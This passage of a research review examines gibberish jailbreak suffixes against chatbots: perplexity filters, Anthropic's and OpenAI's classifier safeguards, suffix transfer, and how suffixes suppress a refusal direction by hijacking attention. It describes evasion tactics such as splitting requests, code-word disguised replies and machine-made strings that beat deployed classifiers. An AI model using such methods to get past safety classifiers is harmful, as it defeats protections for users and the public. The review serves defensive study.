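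They also tested two techniques that lower a prompt's average perplexity to evade a perplexity filter. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, the new filter reduced the techniques' success rates from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%. Because it checks segments of a prompt rather than an average, it can catch prompts that a perplexity threshold would miss.

The filter sometimes deletes ordinary text. In 2.9% of the attack tests, it removed everything, including the request. On most standard tests of language ability, models with the filter scored within 1.5% of their usual result, but accuracy fell by 3.0% to 5.1% on two tests of everyday reasoning. Khachaturov and Mullins call these changes minimal, but a company with many users might disagree, especially since the researchers also warn that unusual phrasing in a legitimate prompt can trigger the filter.

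All the attack suffixes in the test came from the AmpleGCG models, which had also supplied much of the filter's training data. The results therefore show that the filter recognises new suffixes of a type it was trained on, but not how it would handle suffixes from a search method absent from that data.

### Classifiers around deployed models

Anthropic and OpenAI now add classifiers that assess the subject or harmfulness of a conversation, whatever its perplexity. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that adds two language models as classifiers to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. One reads the prompt. The other reads the reply as Claude writes it and estimates after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

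Both classifiers learned from artificial conversations that another model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. The lists in this work concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not cover a request about some other crime with a gibberish suffix.

Within those topics, the output classifier makes the attacker's task much harder because it can stop a harmful reply however strange the prompt was. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks it helps prevent. A suffix found on an open chatbot has to get past the input classifier, work on Claude, and produce a reply that gets past the output classifier. The attacker also can't run an ordinary gradient search on the classifiers, because their weights are secret.

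To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a set of forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use.

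A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. It used 23.7% more computing power than the chatbot alone. On automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Those tests covered many kinds of attack, so the result does not show how well the system handles gibberish. The paid testers had attacked the much stricter prototype, not this version.

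Further testing revealed weaknesses in judging prompts and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or had the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a reply about "food flavourings", which looks harmless unless the reader knows that the prompt used the phrase as code for chemicals. The newer system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with its prompt.

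Processing everything twice with a capable model takes a lot of compute, so the production version works in two stages. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activations, first scores every conversation. Only suspicious ones go to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. An attacker can get through either by keeping the probe's score low, so that the classifier never runs, or by keeping the combined score low. When Anthropic ran this version on real traffic in December 2025, without affecting users, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

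Cunningham and colleagues also paid testers to attack four versions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
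| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but the counts are small. If it had been no better than the separate classifiers, there would have been roughly a 12% chance of finding one attack or none in 198,000 attempts, assuming independent attempts. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests. The large reduction in computing is clearer, since it added only 3.5% as much as the separate classifiers.

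OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier, which needs more compute, examines only the conversations that do. Both companies in effect follow the 2023 suggestion to send suspicious prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them. Many more false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that only passes prompts on than in one that refuses them.

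Getting past a classifier can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that break up the request and disguise the reply, using hard science questions instead of harmful ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without them, 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods suggests that an attacker who kept looking might find one that lowers accuracy less.

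Paid testers working by hand also provide only limited evidence of what automated attacks can do. Experts outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that machine-made strings had defeated the deployed classifiers of Anthropic and OpenAI for about $330 and $210 respectively, and that both companies had since developed countermeasures.

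### Unnatural prompts that need no gradient search

People can also produce strange inputs without gradient search. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that prompts involving repeated words could make a production version of ChatGPT emit passages from its training data. Changing individual characters can also make text classifiers err, as *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* shows.

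A perplexity filter would score these two kinds of input quite differently. A repeated word soon becomes easy to predict, like the rows of exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's data, so a long run of it would probably score low. Changed characters tend to raise perplexity more than attacks that replace whole tokens do.

### What real attackers send

Researchers measured the 2023 transfer rates on public chatbots and carried out every attack on a filter described above. Their results show what is possible, but not what people with bad intentions do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this distinction in reviewing supposedly real-world attacks on machine-learning systems, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. It found that some cases were academics testing live products without malice, and that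 it was unclear who else would want to carry out the same attacks.

The best-known sceptical argument predates GCG. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the sophisticated attacks researchers study. In slides on the work, Apruzzese reports that he searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

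A database of reported incidents can miss attacks that nobody noticed or whose cause nobody identified. The researchers therefore also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. This can happen even when nobody has run a search against the detector, so the figure is not a count of sophisticated attacks either.

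*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders on computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It adds that attackers cannot see the detector's gradients and that these systems do not take queries from outsiders.

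Neither reason applies well to chatbots. Anyone can download an open chatbot and compute its gradients, and public chatbots are built to answer outsiders' queries. Because strings can transfer between models, real attackers might also send gibberish without ever computing a gradient, by copying a published string or using a generator such as AmpleGCG. Companies can easily block the well-known strings, as Alon and Kamfonas suggest has happened with one of the original examples, but not those that nobody has published.

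The available evidence suggests that people attacking chatbots mostly use readable prompts. WildChat's real conversations show little sign of GCG-style strings, although such a sample could easily miss a few determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues' testers mostly used role-play, gradual escalation and similar methods. Some tried encoded text, but the two most successful approaches were rewording requests to sound innocent and getting the model to give very long answers. The testers were paid volunteers working under test rules, so their methods are only a rough guide to what criminals do.

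None of these works measures what share of real attempts to misuse chatbots use unreadable prompts, and other public information is hard to interpret. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, says that social media posts make models look very easy to break, while some company papers make it look hard. People also have a reason to post surprising successes but not failed strings of gibberish, so counting posts wouldn't reveal the share either.

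An attacker who could use either readable or gibberish prompts would usually start with readable ones because they can be much faster to produce. Alon and Kamfonas needed 50 hours on a data-centre processor to run GCG on 67 harmful requests, or about 45 minutes per request, while rewording a refused request by hand can take seconds. This preference could change as classifiers get better at catching ordinary rewording and generators like AmpleGCG produce suffixes faster, so attackers' past habits don't reliably predict what a well-defended system will receive.

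## Do gibberish strings carry meaning that different models share?

Ignoring a surrogate's errors on gibberish is easier to justify if the original network's response to gibberish is noise, because noise would reveal little about how the network works. But if several separately trained models respond to a strange string in the same way, the string probably contains something they all learned to use. Some adversarial suffixes transfer between models, which hints at this, but a successful attack shows only that a safeguard failed, not what information the model extracted from the string.

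### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers first had this debate about images. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture altered so slightly that people hardly notice, yet a neural network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that help predict the right label, whereas many researchers had attributed these errors to flaws in the networks.

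They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation holds under any small change an attacker is allowed to make. Some features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will rely on these features as readily as on robust ones, such as a visible tail or ear.

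To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They changed each picture slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then used the network's incorrect output as the label. A picture might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

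In one version, they picked the new labels at random, so the visible content of a picture gave almost no information about its label. The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, so guessing would get 10% right. In a harder version, the labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds in ordinary pictures.

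This could explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that exploits those features in one network should often fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures and found that the original adversarial images most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures. This pattern fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

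Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial images do not work this way. He changed the search so that each image had to fool one target network while ten others still classified it correctly. His images fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Images from the standard search fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his images, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, because it had learned to match the visible content to the false labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

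Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features.

Other work suggests the features are less alien to people. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust cues could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label experiment. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

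The dispute matters for surrogates because Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a network that relies on fragile features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Making the explanation more readable hides part of what the network uses.

### Gibberish that other models can translate

A text version of this argument needs strings that look meaningless to people but carry information to models. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for such strings in *Prompts have evil twins*. They looked for unintelligible prompts that produce much the same replies as a given natural prompt, and found that these "evil twins" transfer between models. One of them, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", makes several models more likely to explain how stars form than a plain question about it does. The string is not entirely meaningless, since it contains "stars" and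 pieces of "production".

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested the idea more directly. They started with a natural sentence, shuffled its words and inserted special characters. They then used a search like GCG, changing one token at a time, to make two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, as likely as possible to reproduce the original sentence when asked to translate the string into natural language. For short invented facts, the translation matched the original exactly 56% of the time and, according to an automated test, had the right meaning 86% of the time.

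Duan and colleagues then gave the strings to other models as background for questions in plain English. One set of strings encoded fictional facts about companies and people, generated by GPT-3.5 so that models could not answer from memory. The other encoded 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level questions. They also tested each model with the natural text and the shuffled text from which the search had started. The search had not used any of the five models below.

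| Model | Facts, natural | Facts, unnatural | Facts, shuffled | Arithmetic, natural | Arithmetic, unnatural | Arithmetic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
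| Average | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The strings gave these models usable information. On arithmetic, the five models did better than the two used in the search, which averaged 0.31, so the strings can't depend entirely on quirks of those two. The effect doesn't depend on chat training either. Base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which had learned only to continue text, answered 38% and 42% of the arithmetic strings correctly when given eight worked examples in plain English.

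The exact rates depend on how the researchers presented the strings. When they sent the background and the question as separate conversation turns, Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.63 to 0.84 on facts but fell from 0.50 to 0.40 on arithmetic.

### How much is recovery from noise?

People may be able to understand some of the information that survives in a string, because the search starts from the original words and many of them remain. In one arithmetic problem, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The unnatural version still has the three numbers and the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", among fragments of code and stray words such as "algebra" and "dinner". A patient person could probably work out much of the problem from this version.

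Shuffled text shows roughly how much the words alone contribute. On facts, it gave an average accuracy of 0.54, and the search raised this to 0.80, closing about 59% of the gap between shuffled and natural text. On arithmetic, where it matters more which number belongs to which object, the search closed about 44% of the gap.

The models that did best on shuffled text also did best on the searched strings. On facts, the five models rank in the same order on both, and on arithmetic the order is nearly the same, with Llama-3-8B the exception. We would expect this if reading the strings depended mostly on a general skill at recovering a message from noise, but with only five models the match could be partly luck.

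The search raised accuracy above that of shuffled text even though it replaced some of the original words, and the reason is unclear. The added tokens might carry meaning that people cannot see. The search might also have partly undone the shuffling, since its objective does not reward unreadability and more readable strings are usually easier to translate. Testing people on the same strings and questions would help distinguish these explanations.

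Duan and colleagues tried removing the original words from both the starting string and the tokens the search could choose. They report that performance was much worse, but give no figures, and they acknowledge that their strings are not fully unnatural. This is the most direct evidence on the point, and it suggests that much of the strings' effect comes from the original words that remain in them.

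They also compared the strings with a simpler way of damaging text, which keeps only the tokens that most affect a model's output. With 70% of the tokens left, four models answered 12% to 25% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the searched strings. This comparison overstates the advantage of the searched strings, because dropping tokens can remove a number that the answer requires. In the starfish example, the shortened text has lost the 14, while the searched string still has it.

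Duan and colleagues give a fairly ordinary explanation of how models read the strings. When they removed tokens one at a time, those that also occurred in the natural sentence tended to have the largest effect on the model's final activations. The model's internal representation of a string also became more like that of the natural sentence once the model had read the question, so the question seems to help the model put the words together. Duan and colleagues warn that a string might behave differently from its natural version in an unrelated context, so it isn't a synonym in the usual sense.

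### Training on unnatural instructions

Ilyas and colleagues had shown that a network could learn from adversarial images, and Duan and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They replaced a shortened version of each instruction with an unnatural one and left the answers in plain English. They fine-tuned three base models on this data and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the natural instructions. GPT-4o judged which gave better replies to new requests in plain English. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, or about half on average.

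A tie proves little by itself, because a base model can learn to follow instructions from the answers alone. So Duan and colleagues also trained some models with random tokens in place of each instruction and others with no instruction. In the GPT-4o comparisons, the models trained on unnatural instructions beat both by a large margin. The gap was smaller on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

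| Base model | Natural instructions | Unnatural instructions | Empty instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

For the two smaller models, even natural instructions improved the score by only 2 to 4 points over no instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better after training with empty or random instructions than with natural ones. So the test could hardly have detected a difference between natural and unnatural instructions in these models. The result for Llama-3-70B is more convincing because both kinds of instruction beat the controls by more than 11 points.

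Even there, the model may have learned from the original words left in the instructions. Random tokens and empty instructions remove those words, so neither control can separate the effect of the words from that of any hidden features. Shuffled instructions would have been a better control.

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models on unnatural arithmetic problems and tested them on new ones from the same search. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on natural problems and 14.5% or less with empty or random ones. The strings must therefore share some regularities, but these could be artifacts of the search method.

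### Words that the search was not asked to find

Leftover words from the original prompt matter less in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), because its search did not try to preserve that prompt. The researchers took natural text, let a model continue it, and searched for ten tokens that would make the model produce exactly the same continuation. Their main analysis covers 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data.

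Many of the gibberish strings contained words related to the continuation. One that led the model to write about an attack on "the body's own tissues" included "autoimmune" and "antibodies". The last token was especially important and usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation. These two tokens occurred together in the training data about as often as neighbouring pairs in ordinary text do, while most neighbouring pairs inside the strings never occurred there.

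Other tokens mattered much less. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the continuation. They then tried 10,000 common alternatives for each remaining token. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer replacements that left the continuation unchanged, and these were often close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated replacements. These tokens seem to act as filler, meaning that some token has to be there but it hardly matters which.

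Only about 3% of replacements changed just one word of the output. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string turned "the largest city in Arizona" into the largest city in Canada. In 59% of these single-word changes, the new output word was closer in meaning to the replacement token. This tendency is modest, but it is evidence against the idea that the strings work as arbitrary passwords.

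Shuffling the strings' tokens almost always ruined the continuation, so the strings were not simply bags of keywords either. Natural prompts gave similar results in these tests. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of a natural prompt's tokens without changing what the model wrote next, often leaving something close to gibberish. Much of the grammar in the natural prompts also seems to have had no effect on the model's output.

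Only 27% of the strings for the study's one chat-tuned model could lose a token, compared with 60% to 86% for the other models. Most attack research concerns chat-tuned models, so this difference is worth studying in more of them.

### Different activations, similar outputs

Three of the same researchers had earlier reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written and machine-made prompts for retrieving facts, such as the continent a place belongs to, in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The larger model answered 46.1% of questions correctly with machine-made prompts and 28.8% with human-written ones, although the machine-made prompts had about 75 times the perplexity.

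Machine-made prompts differed from human-written ones at every stage Kervadec and colleagues examined. They concentrated the model's attention on fewer tokens, gave more confident predictions, and activated different units in the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. The comparison included prompts made of arbitrary points in embedding space, which match no real tokens and so cannot be typed.

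Human prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of at least 0.60 in both models. When a human prompt was paired with a machine-made string of real tokens, the correlation was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one. A surrogate that predicts answers from the units active on ordinary prompts could therefore fail on gibberish even when the model gives the right answer.

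Kervadec and colleagues also looked at which vocabulary items most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words. Units typical of machine-made strings responded more to code, symbols and word fragments, though less clearly in the larger model. This part of the evidence is thin because only four units in each model met the criteria for machine-made strings.

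These prompts work only on trained models. When Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, the resulting strings got no answers right in nearly all cases. The search therefore can't extract correct answers from just any network of that design. The result shows little about gibberish in particular, because an untrained network has no facts to retrieve and should fail with human prompts too.

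*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) is the closest to a replication of this work on newer models. They made evil twins for 17 open models, both base and chat-tuned, and trained simple classifiers to distinguish the twins from natural prompts using the model's activations. The classifiers needed only a small number of activations to reach high accuracy, which is consistent with Kervadec and colleagues' conclusion that the model represents the two kinds of prompt differently.

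Melamed and colleagues then set the most distinctive activations to zero. If gibberish depended on a separate pathway, this should have disrupted the twins much more than the natural prompts. In most layers of each model, it disrupted both about equally. A classifier can evidently tell two kinds of input apart by activations that matter to both. So the gap that Kervadec and colleagues found may be real without there being a separate mechanism for unnatural text.

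It is uncertain how far this extends to current systems. The most capable model in Duan and colleagues' tests was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the other studies used open models whose activations researchers could inspect. A more capable model might be better at recovering words from noise, as Llama-3-70B was than Llama-3-8B, without being more susceptible to features that people cannot see.

### From translatable strings to attack suffixes

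Duan and colleagues searched for strings that preserve the meaning of a sentence. A GCG suffix only has to change how the model responds to a plain English request, which it may do without encoding any message. Evidence that models can recover the meaning of damaged text therefore doesn't show that attack suffixes have meaning.

Nakkiran's experiment suggests that suffixes that work on many models may exploit something those models learned in common, while others may exploit blind spots of one model. But a suffix can also fail on a new model because that model's developers trained it more thoroughly to refuse. Failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a blind spot in chatbots than in Nakkiran's networks, which differed only in their random starting weights.

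A blind spot found in only one network is still a real property of that network. A surrogate that is a separately trained copy may well lack it, as Nakkiran's new networks did. The surrogate would then be most likely to disagree with the original on strings that depend on the original's peculiarities, and a test on ordinary text could miss these disagreements.

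## What does a gibberish suffix do inside a model?

Researchers study how a suffix works by comparing a model's activations on a harmful request with and without the suffix. In the open models they have studied, a successful suffix weakens an internal signal that normally leads to refusal, mainly through the last few tokens before the reply begins. The model uses the same signal and tokens when it processes ordinary prompts, so a surrogate built from ordinary text could contain everything that a suffix acts on and still predict the model's response incorrectly.

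A chat model processes a prompt in layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, called an activation vector, and every layer adds something to it. Within a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token, and these weights differ from prompt to prompt. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last token's vector. In a chatbot, that token is the last of a few fixed template tokens that the software adds after the user's message to mark where the reply starts. The message can therefore affect the first word only if attention carries information from it to that last token.

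### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For each model, they averaged the activation vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (1/n) · Σ aᵢ − (1/m) · Σ bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the vector for the i-th of n harmful requests, and bⱼ is the vector for the j-th of m harmless ones. All the vectors come from the same layer and template token. The result, r, is the refusal direction. Each combination of layer and template token gives a different candidate, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same definition to 450 requests of each kind and then scales r to a length of one.

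Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. If the harmful requests average (5, 5) and the harmless ones average (2, 1), then r is (3, 4), which has length 5. We score a vector by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of r, adding the results and dividing by 5. The harmful average scores (15 + 20)/5 = 7, and the harmless average scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2. A harmful request at (4, 7) scores (12 + 28)/5 = 8, a little above the harmful average.

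Any two groups of prompts will have different averages, so the difference alone does not show that the model uses r to decide whether to refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. When they removed the component along r throughout the network, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added r to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began refusing them. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Both results held across models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

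What r represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues say that it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computed a second direction, for harmfulness, the same way, but at the last token of the request instead of a template token. In Llama 3, moving harmless requests along either direction produced refusals, up to 94% of the time for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. But the two directions had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. So a model could still represent a request as harmful when its refusal score is low.

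### How one suffix changes the score

Arditi and colleagues also did a preliminary study of adversarial suffixes, using a single suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a suffix of random tokens of the same length. The random suffix left the vectors closely aligned with the refusal direction, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The effect evidently depends on the particular tokens in the suffix.

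The evidence is mixed on whether the model also stops representing the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adversarial suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness, but *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken it. Both findings could be right if different attacks act at different points, or if the studies' measures of harmfulness captured different things.

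### Which suffixes transfer

One suffix on one small model is weak evidence. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues ran a far larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026). They used four chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They had 10,000 GCG suffixes for each model, 100 per request. They tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, which gave 990,000 observations per model. A larger Llama model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

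Ball and colleagues used three measurements to predict whether a suffix would work on a new request. To illustrate all three with the two-dimensional example, suppose a suffix moves the request at (4, 7) to (5, 0), where it scores (15 + 0)/5 = 3.

- Refusal connectivity is the request's score before anyone adds a suffix. Here it is 8.
- Suffix push is the drop in the score when the suffix is added, here 8 − 3 = 5.
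- Orthogonal shift is the distance the vector moves at right angles to r. The whole movement is (1, −7). Moving 5 units back along r accounts for (−3, −4) of it, which leaves (4, −3), also of length 5.

(Ball and colleagues do not divide by the length of r when computing the first two. This changes the units but not the comparisons below, because they rescaled all three measurements.)

They also tested the more obvious explanation that a suffix transfers when the new request is similar in meaning to the one it was built for. They measured similarity using the model's own activations and a separate model designed to compare sentences. Similarity explained under 5% of the variance in transfer. A suffix therefore probably does not work by adding a hidden remark about the subject of the request, since such a remark should help most on related requests.

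The other measurements predicted transfer much better. The table shows the results of a regression that includes all three and their pairwise interactions. A positive number means that higher values go with more successful attacks.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
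| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a measurement rises by one standard deviation. All are statistically significant except connectivity on Llama-3.2-1B. On Qwen, the regression gives a typical suffix on a typical request about a 3% chance of success. If the push is one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to about 39%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same change nearly triples the chance, from about 0.14% to 0.41%, but almost every attack still fails.

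Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where connectivity mattered more. The orthogonal shift was secondary. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, a larger shift went with more successful attacks on all four models. When they added the other measurements to the regression, the shift's effect shrank on every model except Vicuna and was negative on Vicuna and Llama-2. The reason may be that suffixes that push hard against refusal also tend to cause a larger orthogonal shift, so testing the shift alone also picked up the effect of the push.

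Connectivity, by contrast, predicted transfer only on Vicuna when used alone, but also on Qwen and Llama-2 when combined with push. Arithmetic may explain this. The score after the suffix is connectivity (the starting score) minus push, so connectivity is little help in predicting the final score unless we also know the push. If two requests receive the same push, the one that starts with the higher score also ends with the higher score.

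The result for push partly follows from how push is measured. The refusal direction separates requests models usually refuse from requests they usually answer. A suffix that gets the model to answer will probably lower the score however it works, so the correlation alone can't show that the drop in the score caused the compliance. Arditi and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a causal role because they changed the activations directly.

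The three measurements also leave much unexplained, especially on Llama-3.2-1B. Giving each request and each suffix its own baseline success rate in the regression raised the share of variation explained to between 66% and 87%, so some requests are easier to attack and some suffixes are stronger for reasons these measurements don't capture. Adding similarity of meaning to the measurements does little to close this gap, raising the share they explain by less than 2 percentage points on every model.

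There is less evidence on transfer across models. Suffixes built on Llama-3.2-1B and tested on Qwen showed much the same pattern, with push helping transfer and connectivity hindering it, though this analysis had only 9,900 observations. In the other direction, so few attacks succeeded that none of the three measurements had a statistically significant effect.

### The last tokens before the reply

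The refusal score shows what the suffix changes, but not how. The suffix comes before the template tokens, so it can only affect them through attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced this path in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using their roughly 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B. The strongest of these worked on 20% to 60% of requests.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' first method, attention knockout, blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens and leaves everything else in place. When they stopped the template tokens from receiving information directly from the suffix, the attacks failed, even though the suffix was still in the prompt and could still affect other tokens. This shows that the attacks needed the direct connection.

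Knockout can show that a connection is necessary, but not that it is enough to produce the effect. To test that, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They copied the activations at the template tokens from successful attacks into runs where the attack would otherwise have failed. This often made the model comply. Much of the suffix's effect must therefore be present at the template tokens before the model writes anything.

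Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention adds at the template tokens. The suffixes dominated those tokens about 1.5 times as strongly as other text did, and suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more. When the researchers damped this effect, attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of ordinary ability. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation that the dominance helps attacks succeed. The small loss of ability also suggests that ordinary prompts seldom depend on one stretch of text having so much influence. Some attacks still worked, so either the damping was incomplete or the suffixes also work in other ways.

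Arditi and colleagues found the same pattern in a small study. They picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. The eight heads normally gave most of their attention to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped. Random suffixes did not have this effect.

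*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the attention findings with the refusal direction across several models and attack methods. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. Sinks also occur in ordinary prompts, often at punctuation marks or template tokens. The paper reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, and that their effects add up from layer to layer and reduce the model's alignment with refusal. Weakening the influence of these sinks cut attack success by up to 84%, though the typical reduction may be much smaller.

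### Why the right parts can give the wrong prediction

In these studies, the suffix acts on mechanisms that ordinary requests also use. The same heads contribute to refusal, the same template tokens gather information from the prompt, and the same direction separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The suffix differs from ordinary text in how strongly it affects them. A surrogate fitted to ordinary text might therefore include all the right parts and still mispredict their output. None of these studies built a surrogate, so they do not test this inference directly.

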